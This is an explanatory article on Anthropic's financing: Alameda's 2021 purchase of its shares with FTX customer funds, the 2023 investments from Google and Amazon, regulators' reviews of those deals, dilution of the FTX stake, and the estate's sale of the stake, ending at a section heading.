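# Anthropic's 2023 fundraising from Google and Amazon and the sale of FTX's stake

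## What FTX bought and what happened to it when FTX collapsed

Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, founded Anthropic in early 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI. The San Francisco artificial intelligence company develops the Claude language models. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, attribute the founders' departure from OpenAI partly to a worry that it was putting commercial products ahead of safety research. In October 2021 the trading firm Alameda Research invested $500 million in Anthropic. Alameda and its sister company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt thirteen months later, and the Anthropic shares became an asset for repaying FTX's customers. Anthropic raised billions of dollars from Google, Amazon and others in 2023, and FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion.

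In 2017, Sam Bankman-Fried, a former trader at the firm Jane Street, founded Alameda, which traded for its own profit. Two years later he founded FTX, a marketplace where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies. He was also a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Many of its members worry that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and that worry linked him to Anthropic. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same circles, and mutual acquaintances introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI.

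### The Series B round

Anthropic's first funding round, the Series A, raised $124 million in 2021 and was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Anthropic said its Series B raised $580 million and was led by Bankman-Fried. It listed the other investors as Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which the EA Forum gives as the former name of Polaris Ventures. Ellison was a senior figure at Alameda and Singh at FTX, so Bankman-Fried's colleagues also invested in the round. Alameda provided $500 million, which leaves about $80 million from the other five investors combined.

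Reports that FTX invested in Anthropic in 2021 and reports that it led a 2022 round describe the same $500 million, which Alameda paid about six months before Anthropic announced the round. Unchained, reporting on the court motion in which FTX's administrators asked to sell the shares, dates the payment to October 2021, as does The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*. Anthropic announced the round on 29 April 2022, the date on SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022).

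The two rounds together raised $704 million, 71% of it from Alameda. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. Tallinn has argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start without backers like him, though he was talking mostly about the smaller Series A. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese business article on the investment, quotes Anjney Midha, another early investor, recalling that he took the company to 22 investment firms in 2021 and 21 refused. Early investors like to tell such stories about successful companies, but the refusals are some reason to doubt that another investor would have put in $500 million that autumn.

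### The price, and four terms needed later

Court papers cited by Huxiu put the purchase at 44,539,240 shares of Series B preferred stock. ("Preferred" shares usually rank ahead of ordinary ones if someone buys the company or it closes down.) These shares are the FTX stake, whichever company in the group held them at a given moment. The price follows by division:

$500,000,000 ÷ 44,539,240 ≈ $11.23 a share.

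Anthropic has since split its shares, replacing each old share with several new ones, so $11.23 cannot be compared directly with a share price from 2026.

The stake came to 13.56% of Anthropic. If FTX paid $500 million for it, Anthropic's post-money valuation (its value just after the round, including the new money) was $500 million ÷ 0.1356, or about $3.7 billion. Subtracting the $580 million raised in the round gives a value of roughly $3.1 billion beforehand. The same percentage implies a total of about 328 million shares.

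A press report from the period put the valuation at $4 billion, which would make Alameda's share 12.5%. The difference may be only rounding. It could also come from the share count, since a $4 billion valuation at $11.23 a share implies about 356 million shares, and there is more than one way to count a company's shares.

In a simplified example, a company's founders hold 80 shares, and an investor pays $20 for 20 new ones, at $1 each. This is a priced round, meaning the investor gets new shares at once, at an agreed price. The investor now owns 20% of the company's 100 shares, and the post-money valuation is $100.

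A year later, the company holds a second priced round and sells 25 new shares to another investor at $2 each. The first investor still has 20 shares, but they now make up 16% of the 125 total. This fall in percentage is called dilution. The first investor hasn't lost money here, since the 20 shares are now worth $40, twice what the investor paid. When a company sells new shares too cheaply, existing investors do lose value, but the loss comes from the low price rather than the smaller percentage.

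Now suppose the company borrows $60 on a convertible note, a loan that can later turn into shares on terms set in the note. Here the price is $3 a share, so the note could become 20 shares. The company has also promised its employees options on 15 more. None of these 35 shares exists yet. The first investor owns 20 of the 125 shares already issued, or 16%. On a fully diluted count, which includes the promised shares, it owns 20 of 160, or 12.5%. Both figures are correct, but comparing a percentage from one count with one from the other makes the change look larger or smaller than it was. This matters for the FTX stake, which had fallen to 7.84% on a fully diluted basis by January 2024.

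### What the shares did not give

Tallinn, who invested in the same round, has written that FTX bought non-voting shares in Anthropic when the company was already well under way.

In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), Dario Amodei described Bankman-Fried as optimistic about AI's progress and interested in safety, and so a good fit as an investor. But Amodei said he had seen enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. He added that Bankman-Fried's conduct proved "much, much, much more extreme and bad than I ever imagined."

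Amodei was speaking almost three years after the collapse, when any founder would like to say they had been wary, and only his word supports his account of his motives. The terms are better supported, because Tallinn describes them in the same way. They are unusual enough to need explaining, since an investor who supplies most of a company's money would normally expect a say in running it.

Non-voting shares limit a holder's say in the company but need not limit the holder's financial return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed on the stock market, describes a present-day non-voting class, Class N. Holders of these shares have the same rights as holders of the ordinary Class A shares except on voting and conversion, and they have no vote "except as otherwise required by law." If the company doubles in value, they gain as much per share as Class A holders.

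### How customers' money reached Anthropic

Alameda had no right to invest the $500 million. The most detailed account comes from Peter Easton, an accounting professor who testified for the prosecution at Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023. *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), a filing by FTX customers in the bankruptcy case, includes the transcript.

Easton began with an internal message in which Bankman-Fried wrote that $500 million had to go to Anthropic and should come from an account of Alameda Research Ventures, Alameda's investment arm. He then traced the money back through bank records. FTX customers' deposits had gone into a series of Alameda bank accounts used to receive them. From there, $500 million moved to another Alameda account that did not hold customers' money, and that account paid Anthropic.

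Money from different sources mixes in a bank account, so this kind of tracing often shows only the minimum amount that came from customers. For Alameda's $300 million investment in the venture firm K5 Global, Easton found $127 million in the relevant accounts that might have come from other sources, so at least $173 million had to be customers' money. For the Anthropic investment, he described a transfer of customer funds that matched the full $500 million.

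He was a witness for one side, but the other evidence supports his testimony. Kavuri and colleagues cite Bankman-Fried's own testimony about the transfer and quote FTX's new management conceding that the group's ventures were "all paid for using comingled and misappropriated funds."

Alameda could do this because FTX had exempted it from the limits on other customers. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that Alameda had a credit line of up to $65 billion on the exchange, which let it spend $8 billion of customers' money, Forkast reported. In June 2022, well before anyone outside noticed the shortfall, FTX had around $2 billion on hand against more than $11 billion in deposits, according to Easton's figures in CoinDesk's *‘Oh, Yes’: Accounting Prof Says Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX Definitely Mishandled Customers' Money* (2023). Prosecutors treated taking deposits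 for investments as the crime, regardless of what the investments later earned, according to Fortune (2023).

### November 2022

An exchange in this condition can keep operating as long as few customers withdraw their money at once. In early November 2022, a report on Alameda's balance sheet set off a panic, and the rush of withdrawals exposed a shortfall of about $8 billion. The Anthropic purchase accounted for about a sixteenth of that shortfall. FTX could not use its 44.5 million Anthropic shares to meet withdrawals, because Anthropic was a private company and the shares could not be sold quickly.

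FTX and more than 100 affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The court later valued customers' claims as of that day, known as the petition date. John J. Ray III replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive and ran the bankrupt companies, together called the FTX estate, for the benefit of creditors. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

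The shares passed automatically to the bankruptcy estate. Under section 541 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the estate includes "all legal or equitable interests of the debtor in property" at the moment the case begins. An FTX company owned the shares on the petition date, so the estate could keep or sell them. Anthropic had no claim to them because it had issued them and been paid in full a year earlier, and a buyer's later bankruptcy does not undo a completed sale.

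The serious rival claim came from FTX's customers. In their February 2024 filing, Kavuri and colleagues relied on an exception in the same section. When a bankrupt company holds only the legal title to something and someone else holds the real, "equitable" interest, that interest stays out of the estate. FTX's terms of service said that customers kept title to what they deposited. Kavuri and colleagues argued that if the deposits had always been the customers' property, so were the shares that Alameda had bought with them. If the claim had succeeded, the shares, or the money from selling them, would have gone to customers of FTX's main exchange instead of the common pool, and nothing would have been returned to Anthropic.

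### Who would control Anthropic?

None of this was clear to outsiders when FTX fell. Anthropic's governing documents were not public, and in the effective altruism movement, where many people knew the company and cared how it handled dangerous technology, some asked online who would now end up in charge of it. Would whoever bought the shares get a seat on the board? One participant wondered how a public benefit corporation could have a valuation at all. (It can. Such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, but it may still pay them profits.)

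The better answers were guesses, and some were good. One commenter thought the shares might carry no votes and expected the estate to try to sell them, perhaps under restrictions on who could buy. The same person was wrong to suspect that Bankman-Fried held the shares personally, which would have forced the estate to reach his own assets first, and to doubt that the estate would recover anything close to what FTX had paid. An FTX subsidiary, which Unchained names as Clifton Bay, had bought the shares, and the estate eventually got back more than two and a half times the purchase price.

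FTX's collapse did not put control of Anthropic up for sale, because Bankman-Fried had no board seat and the shares the estate inherited had no votes. Even if a later buyer had gained votes with the shares, a stake of under 14% could not have outvoted all the other shareholders. Anthropic has since separated ownership from control much further. Under the structure in its 2026 filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect a majority of the directors. A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Unlike FTX's stake, the trust's shares and the founders' special share carry no claim on the company's value.

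## The 2023 investments from Google, Amazon and others

At the start of 2023 FTX, Anthropic's largest backer, was bankrupt, and Anthropic needed far more money than FTX had invested. Training a large language model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and most AI start-ups rent those chips from cloud companies. During 2023 Google and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, promised Anthropic a combined total of more than $6 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy much of its computing from them.

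### Five deals in a year

Google was the first of these companies to invest. In February 2023, the press reported that it was investing about $300 million, the figure Silicon UK gives in *UK Competition Regulator Clears $4bn Amazon Anthropic AI Deal*. According to reports at the time, Google got a stake of about 10%, which implies a valuation of around $3 billion, and Anthropic was to spend the money on Google's cloud. The two companies announced a cloud partnership that month but did not disclose the size of the investment.

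In May Anthropic raised $450 million in its Series C, a priced round. The venture capital firm Spark Capital led the round, and Google also invested. Anthropic did not publish a valuation, but press reports put it at about $4.1 billion, only a little more than the $3.7 billion implied by FTX's purchase a year and a half earlier.

Amazon's deal was much larger. On 25 September 2023, Amazon and Anthropic announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion. Amazon invested $1.25 billion at first and used its option to invest another $2.75 billion in March 2024. In return, Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its main cloud provider and agreed to use Amazon's AI chips. It also made a long-term commitment to offer its models on Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use AI models from several developers.

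Patel (2023), in *Amazon Anthropic*, an analysis written a week after the announcement, argued that the headline sums meant little because Amazon was probably paying in cloud credits. Providing a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon less than a dollar. Patel was guessing about the form of payment, but cash would also have cost Amazon less than the headline sums suggest, since some of it would come back to AWS as revenue.

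In October Google made a second commitment of up to $2 billion, which Verdict also records. According to press reports, Google paid $500 million immediately and was to pay the rest over time. The same reports described a cloud contract signed some months earlier, under which Anthropic would spend more than $3 billion with Google over several years. If the reports were right, Anthropic's spending commitment was larger than the total Google had agreed to invest.

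The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the last deal, another priced round, which raised $750 million around the end of the year. Press reports put the valuation at about $18 billion, more than four times the figure reported for the Series C.

| Deal | Promised | Paid by end of 2023 | Form | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | about $300 million | about $300 million | not disclosed | about $3 billion (implied) |
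| Series C, May | $450 million | $450 million | priced round | about $4.1 billion |
| Amazon, September | up to $4 billion | $1.25 billion | convertible notes | none set publicly |
| Google, October | up to $2 billion | about $500 million | probably convertible notes | none set publicly |
| Menlo round, year's end | $750 million | unclear | priced round | about $18 billion |

Investors promised Anthropic a total of about $7.5 billion. By the end of 2023, it had received about $2.5 billion of that, not counting the Menlo round.

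### How Amazon's notes turn into shares

In 2023, Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic through a convertible note. The note made Amazon a lender at first rather than a shareholder, so the investment did not change the number of Anthropic shares.

Patel described a note that would convert into stock when Anthropic raised more money. The condition must have been narrower than that, because the Menlo round came only months later and Amazon did not report a conversion until early 2025. GeekWire noted that the conversion roughly coincided with a $3.5 billion funding round in March 2025 and suggested that the round had triggered it. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it converted more notes around Anthropic's Series G round in early 2026.

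When a loan converts, Amazon gets a number of shares equal to the loan amount divided by a conversion price. That price is about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the notes, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), which reports on a filing Anthropic made two days before its stock market listing. At $2.09, a $100 million loan becomes about 47.8 million shares, regardless of their market price. At the $83 a share that investors paid in the listing, those shares would be worth nearly $4 billion.

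The prices of $2.09 and $5.05 are for today's shares. Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026, according to *Adding it Up*, a financial newsletter's comparison of company filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The two prices are equivalent to $20.90 and $50.50 for each pre-split share, for which FTX had paid $11.23.

The totals in Anthropic's final prospectus, published for investors at its listing, fit these prices. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, found that Amazon still held notes with $6.2 billion of principal, convertible into 1,840,444,962 shares at an average of $3.37 each. About $2.2 billion converting at $2.09 and $4.0 billion at $5.05 would produce almost exactly that many shares.

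Amazon lent only $1.25 billion during 2023, so the notes priced at $2.09 in this breakdown must also cover some of the money it paid in March 2024 under the 2023 agreement. The $4.0 billion in notes at $5.05 matches a second $4 billion investment that Amazon announced in November 2024.

Amazon had lent $8 billion in total, so about $1.8 billion had already converted before the listing, probably at less than $2.09 a share. Amazon then held preferred stock equivalent to 1.64 billion of today's shares, and at $2.09 the converted notes would account for only about 860 million of them. The $10 billion of preferred stock that Amazon bought in the second quarter of 2026 is unlikely to account for all of the other 780 million, because Amazon would have had to pay an average of less than $13 a share in a quarter when Anthropic was selling shares at $58.90. Amazon's earliest notes more likely converted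 at a low price, perhaps not far above what FTX paid.

Amazon can convert notes only while its holding stays at or below 12% of Anthropic. Amazon could have waived this cap for the listing but chose not to, so notes for about 293 million shares converted and notes for the other 1.55 billion remained as debt. The remaining notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, for instance because Anthropic has issued shares to others. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted when they fall due.

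The remaining notes also protect Amazon if the share price collapses. They convert at the lowest of the fixed price, the listing price and a ten-day average of the market price, so Amazon would get more shares if the market price fell below the fixed price. The market price would have to fall more than 90% from $83 for that to happen.

Because the number of shares is fixed, the notes become more valuable as Anthropic does. Anthropic had borrowed $6.2 billion under these notes, but it recorded them as a liability of $130.5 billion on 30 September 2026. It booked the $94.3 billion increase over the previous nine months as a charge against its results, although it had paid out no cash. Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion on the same day. Cape Fear Advisors could not fully explain the gap, though some difference is normal when a borrower and a lender value the same debt.

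### What each side wanted

Anthropic needed computing power and a way to reach customers, and the cloud companies could supply both. Many businesses already bought computing from AWS or Google Cloud and could add Claude to the same account.

Google and Amazon wanted a large customer for their data centres, especially for the AI chips they had designed as alternatives to Nvidia's. They also wanted a strong model to offer their own customers. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and was selling OpenAI's models through its cloud, but neither Google nor Amazon could sell them in 2023. Claude added to Google's own range of models, but Amazon needed it more because its own models were weaker.

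Taking money from two rivals improved Anthropic's position, because a start-up with a single cloud backer would have found it harder to refuse that backer's terms. *Summary of phase 1 decision*, from the UK Competition and Markets Authority's review of the Amazon partnership, describes Anthropic's licence to Amazon as non-exclusive. This left Anthropic free to sell the same models through Google, which it did.

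Neither Google nor Amazon got voting rights or a board seat. Dario Amodei had imposed the same limits on Sam Bankman-Fried for reasons to do with Bankman-Fried himself, but the limits on Google and Amazon also had a commercial purpose, because both compete with Anthropic and a director from either would have seen its plans. Not having control also made it easier for the two companies to argue to regulators that they had not acquired Anthropic.

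According to the CMA, Amazon could advise Anthropic on important business matters and had a right to be consulted on them. If anyone tried to take control of Anthropic, Amazon had to be told first and given time to make a counteroffer, though this did not give it the power to block a sale.

Amazon and Google now hold Class N stock, which they cannot vote. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

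### What the regulators found

The CMA examined both partnerships in 2024 to see whether they amounted to mergers. Under UK law, this depends on whether the two companies have stopped being distinct, for instance because one has gained "material influence" over the other's commercial policy. It also depends on whether the business is large enough in the UK, measured by turnover or by the companies' combined share of supply.

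The CMA closed its Amazon inquiry on 27 September 2024 without further review. According to Digital Policy Alert, Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply did not reach 25%. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, although it thought that consultation rights like Amazon's could in principle contribute to such influence.

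The CMA did answer that question for Google, concluding on 19 November 2024 that it had not acquired material influence, as quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation*. Verdict reported that the CMA looked at Google's consultation rights and its roles as a funder, a supplier of computing and a distributor of Claude. The law firm Weil attributes the result mainly to the contracts being non-exclusive, which left Anthropic free to buy computing elsewhere and sell its models through other companies. Amazon was already a second supplier, and this helped clear Google.

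In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), chaired by Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The FTC was using its power to study an industry and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had acquired financial stakes in the AI developers, along with various rights to consultation, control or exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, leave rivals short of computing power and talent, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. The report did not find that these harms had occurred.

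### Suppliers, investors and competitors

Anthropic played down such worries in 2024, saying in response to the Amazon decision that its partnerships "do not diminish our corporate governance independence or freedom to partner with others." It was more guarded in its 2026 prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, quotes its warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Anthropic calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate."

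Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the change of tone does not prove that Anthropic changed its mind. The spending commitments in the same document are better evidence of how much it depends on Google and Amazon. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes this money whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

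Anthropic also depends on cloud companies for sales. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of its revenue came through their marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales and can see some of Anthropic's prices and terms. Anthropic also warns that they may put their own computing needs, or those of other AI companies they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

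Newer agreements tie investment and supply even more closely. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts attached to Anthropic's first public filing that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, several conversion prices and the prices it pays for chips, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the conditions are to meet or whether Anthropic gets a good price for its computing.

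The non-exclusive contracts that mattered to the CMA still give Anthropic some protection because it can move new work from one cloud to another. But doing so would not release it from existing commitments of more than $230 billion, and both suppliers are also its shareholders and competitors.

### The two holdings in November 2026

When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Using a price of $83 a share, Lichtenberg valued Amazon's 1.94 billion shares at about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion at about $147 billion.

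Amazon's 14.6% stake and its 12% cap are percentages of different share counts, so the stake alone does not show a breach. The 14.6% is based on the 13.2 billion shares that existed after the listing. According to 董 in *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*, a Chinese business report on the filing, the cap applies to a "partially diluted" count. Such a count includes some shares not yet issued. Amazon's holding would be exactly 12% of a count of about 16.1 billion. If Amazon could convert all its remaining notes, it would own 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company.

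Most of the money behind these holdings came after 2023. Amazon has invested about $18 billion: $4 billion under the 2023 agreement, $4 billion through the later notes and $10 billion through the preferred stock it bought in 2026. Google had invested about $23 billion before the listing and bought another $10 billion of shares alongside it. Its two 2023 commitments account for at most $2.3 billion of that $33 billion, not counting whatever it put into the Series C.

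Google and Amazon got far more shares per dollar from their early investments than from later ones. Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing added only about 120 million shares, 7% of its holding. Google already owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents obtained by the New York Times, before it had invested most of its money. Amazon's $4 billion from the 2023 agreement is less than a quarter of what it has invested. Converted at $2.09 a share, it becomes about 1.9 billion shares, more than half of what Amazon would own after full conversion.

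## How FTX's share of Anthropic fell from 13.56% to 7.84%

The FTX estate held the same 44.54 million Anthropic shares throughout 2023, while Anthropic's total share count grew. Dividing the stake by each percentage gives the total at the time:

October 2021: 44.54 million ÷ 0.1356 ≈ 328 million shares

January 2024: 44.54 million ÷ 0.0784 ≈ 568 million shares

Anthropic's total share count grew by about 240 million, or 73%, which cut FTX's percentage by 42%. Meanwhile, the price of a new share rose from $11.23 to about $30, raising the value of FTX's stake from $500 million to about $1.34 billion. The company became about 4.6 times as valuable while FTX's percentage fell to 0.58 times its earlier level, so the value of the stake rose to about 2.67 times what it had been, the same multiple as the share price.

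### What each round's investors paid

Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the share price for each round on its *Anthropic stock* page and estimates Anthropic's valuation from the charters the company filed. The first and last share counts in the table come from FTX's percentages. The three in between are rough counts, calculated by dividing Forge Global's valuations by the share prices.

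| Date | Price of a new share | Total shares (approximate) | FTX's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $11.23 | 328 million | 13.56% |
| February 2023 | $11.23 | 358 million | 12.4% |
| May 2023 | $11.23 | 405 million | 11.0% |
| October 2023 | $30.00 | 485 million | 9.2% |
| January 2024 | $30.00 | 568 million | 7.84% |

Investors in Anthropic's Series C in May 2023 paid the same price per share as FTX had nineteen months earlier. Anthropic's valuation was higher only because it had more shares. FTX's ownership had fallen by about two and a half percentage points, but its stake was still worth $500 million. All of the stake's gain in value came when the share price rose to $30 later that year.

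Press estimates of the stake's value in early 2024 were usually a little too high. Multiplying FTX's shares by the $30 share price gives $1.34 billion. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, like other reports, instead took roughly 8% of an $18 billion valuation. But at $30 a share, the $18.4 billion valuation reported for the Menlo round implies 613 million shares, 45 million more than the count used to calculate FTX's 7.84%, so applying that percentage to that valuation mixes two share counts. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* mentions a lower valuation of $15 billion, from the New York Times, which would make the stake worth less than $1.2 billion.

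Unchained reported that the estate wanted to sell quickly, partly to avoid further dilution. Avoiding dilution was a weak reason on its own, since the stake had more than doubled in value while being diluted.

### Which deals added the 240 million shares

The two priced rounds of 2023 account for only about a quarter of the increase of 240 million shares. Forge Global lists 39.8 million Series C shares, and the $750 million Menlo round, at $30 a share, adds 25 million. The total is about 65 million shares, or 27% of the increase.

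Google's first investment probably diluted FTX's stake further. Anthropic announced a Series B of $580 million, which would buy 51.7 million shares at $11.23 each, but Forge Global lists 87.4 million Series B shares. Forge dates them to February 2023, when the press reported Google's investment, and names Google's venture arm among the buyers. The extra 35.8 million shares would be 10% of the company at that date, the stake the press reported for Google. But they would have cost about $400 million, and most reports put Google's investment nearer $300 million, so other investors may have bought some of them.

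Google's second commitment, in October, seems to have been priced at $30 a share. The *Anthropic Report* (2024) from Notice.co, another firm that tracks private shares, shows that Anthropic's charter later authorised 66.7 million Series D-1 shares at that price. Together, those shares would cost $2.0 billion, the most that Google had promised. By the end of 2023, Google had paid about $500 million, enough for about 17 million shares.

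The number of shares from Amazon's notes is harder to calculate because the conversion price of the earliest ones is uncertain. The size of Amazon's holding at the listing suggested a price not far above FTX's. Forge Global's list suggests a higher price, because it includes a series of 77 million shares at $20.93 dated March 2025, around when Amazon's first notes converted. At that price, the $1.25 billion that Amazon had lent by January 2024 becomes about 60 million shares.

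| Source of new shares | Millions of shares | Part of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Series C | 40 | 17% |
| Menlo round | 25 | 10% |
| Extra Series B shares, probably mostly Google's | 36 | 15% |
| Google's October payment | 17 | 7% |
| Amazon's notes, counted as if converted | 60 | 25% |
| Everything else, mainly employees' shares and options | 63 | 26% |

Anthropic has not published a breakdown, so this one is inferred from prices and totals. If it is roughly right, Amazon's notes diluted FTX more than any other deal, although they did not become shares until more than a year later. Sales of shares at a set price explain between 27% and 49% of the increase, depending on whether Google's two investments count as such sales.

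The last row is the remainder after the other five, so it includes any errors in them. Its 63 million shares would be 11% of the company, a plausible amount for staff. Anthropic had about 40 employees when FTX invested, according to Huxiu, and more than 1,000 by the end of 2024. If Amazon's first notes converted at FTX's price of $11.23 instead, they would account for 111 million shares and leave only 11 million for everything else. That seems too few for a company growing so fast, which lends some further support to the higher price.

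The count of 568 million shares cannot have included shares for the full $4 billion Amazon had promised. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon did not lend the remaining $2.75 billion until late March 2024, just before its option expired. At $20.93 a share, the full $4 billion would convert into 191 million shares. Adding the Series C and the Menlo round brings the total to 256 million, more than the entire increase in the share count.

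Charters cause a similar problem because a company may never issue all the shares its charter authorises. The early-2024 charter authorised 185 million Series D shares of various kinds. Notice.co's figure of $5.5 billion for that round wrongly assumes that Anthropic sold all of them.

Amazon's notes may also have reduced the value of FTX's stake. At $30 a share, Amazon's $1.25 billion would have bought 42 million shares, 18 million fewer than at $20.93. FTX would then have owned about 8.1% of Anthropic, and its stake would have been worth roughly $44 million more. But Amazon agreed to lend before anyone had paid $30 a share, so part of the discount rewarded it for investing earlier.

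### If the two percentages use different share counts

The 7.84% is a fully diluted figure, but the basis of the 13.56% is unclear. If the earlier figure left out shares promised to employees, part of the 42% fall comes only from the change in definition.

The $4 billion valuation reported for FTX's round, which implies 356 million total shares and a 12.5% stake for FTX, suggests how large the error could be. From that starting point, the total grew by 212 million shares and FTX's percentage fell by 37%. This increase is 28 million shares smaller, and most of the difference would come out of the last row of the table, because those would be employees' shares that had already been promised in 2021.

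Notice.co lists all 87.4 million Series B shares, including the extra ones, under the round announced in April 2022. The original total of 328 million may therefore already have included the extra shares. If so, Google's first investment explains none of the later increase, and the unexplained part grows to about 98 million shares.

Share counts can differ far more than this. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's final prospectus in November 2026 gave 13.2 billion shares outstanding, and that including every option, note and other promise of shares raised the same day's count by 37%, to about 18.1 billion. The gap was probably much smaller in 2021, when Anthropic was tiny and Amazon's notes did not exist.

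The choice of which shares to count mattered more in January 2024. Excluding only Amazon's unconverted notes lowers the total to about 508 million shares and raises FTX's share to 8.8%. Excluding employees' unexercised options would raise it further. FTX therefore probably held around 9% of the issued stock, and the often-quoted 7.84% included shares that had not yet been issued.

### Did the new money make Anthropic less exposed to FTX?

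A smaller percentage sounds like a weaker tie, but Anthropic was exposed to FTX in several ways, and dilution affected few of them.

Anthropic issued new shares to investors and employees, which reduced FTX's stake from 13.56% to 7.84%. Although its percentage fell, the stake was worth $836 million more in January 2024 than when FTX bought it. The remaining 7.84% was sold in 2024.

FTX's shares carried no votes under their original terms, so dilution would have affected voting power only if a buyer could have converted them into voting stock. The buyer would then have gained a smaller share of the votes.

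New investment was the main reason Anthropic no longer needed FTX as a backer. FTX had provided 71% of the money Anthropic had received after its first two rounds, but only about 16% by the end of 2023, not counting the Menlo round. FTX had paid its original investment in full, so its collapse in November 2022 only deprived Anthropic of a rich investor who might have funded the next round too. Google, Spark Capital and Amazon filled that gap within a year. Huxiu argues that the timing was lucky, since the money might never have arrived if FTX had collapsed before paying. The new investment also made Anthropic reliant on two cloud companies, Google and Amazon.

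Even after the 2023 fundraising, it was unclear who would end up owning FTX's stake, and it stayed unclear until the stake was sold. Cryptonewz (2024) reported that an attempt to sell it in June 2023 had fallen through after months of checks by potential buyers. In March 2024, with all the 2023 deals done, Anthropic was still ruling out Saudi investors on national security grounds, though it remained open to other sovereign funds such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. The higher share price may even have made it harder to find a buyer, because the whole stake now cost more than $1 billion.

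The effect on legal claims to the original $500 million is less certain. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some payments made in the two years before the petition date, including payments meant to defraud creditors. Alameda paid Anthropic thirteen months before that date. Anthropic would have had a strong defence if it acted in good faith, because it gave shares of equal value in return. The FTX customers who objected to the sale in February 2024 did not ask Anthropic for the money back.

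The rising share price gave the estate a practical reason not to undo the purchase. Undoing it would presumably have meant returning the shares in exchange for its $500 million. The estate would have broken even at the Series C price but lost $836 million at $30 a share. The later rounds therefore probably did protect Anthropic indirectly, though there is no public evidence that the estate ever considered suing to undo the purchase. The 2024 sale did not by itself release Anthropic from such a claim. The time limit probably mattered more, since an estate generally has two years from the petition date to sue, which in this case meant until November 2024.

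The fundraising may have drawn more attention to Anthropic's connection to FTX. Amazon announced its investment about a week before Bankman-Fried's trial began, and Anthropic's rising value became an issue in the case. Huxiu says that his lawyers wanted to use FTX's investment as proof of his business judgment, and that prosecutors asked the judge to exclude evidence about Anthropic's valuation. The association continued after the sale. In November 2026, Grigera Naón and Huxiu both retold the story in the week before Anthropic's listing, because the shares had become so valuable. It is hard to say whether this publicity lost Anthropic any customers or investors, but investors promised it about $7.5 billion in the first full year after FTX's collapse, so the connection cannot have deterred many of them.

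## How the estate sold the shares and what they are worth now

The FTX estate needed two attempts to sell its Anthropic shares. Its investment bank, Perella Weinberg, offered them to investors in the first half of 2023 but halted the sale in June. At the $11.23 a share that Series C investors had just paid, the stake would have brought in $500 million. When the estate tried again in 2024, the price was $30 a share, so FTX's creditors probably received several hundred million dollars more than they would have if the first sale had gone through.

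### Two sales at $30 a share

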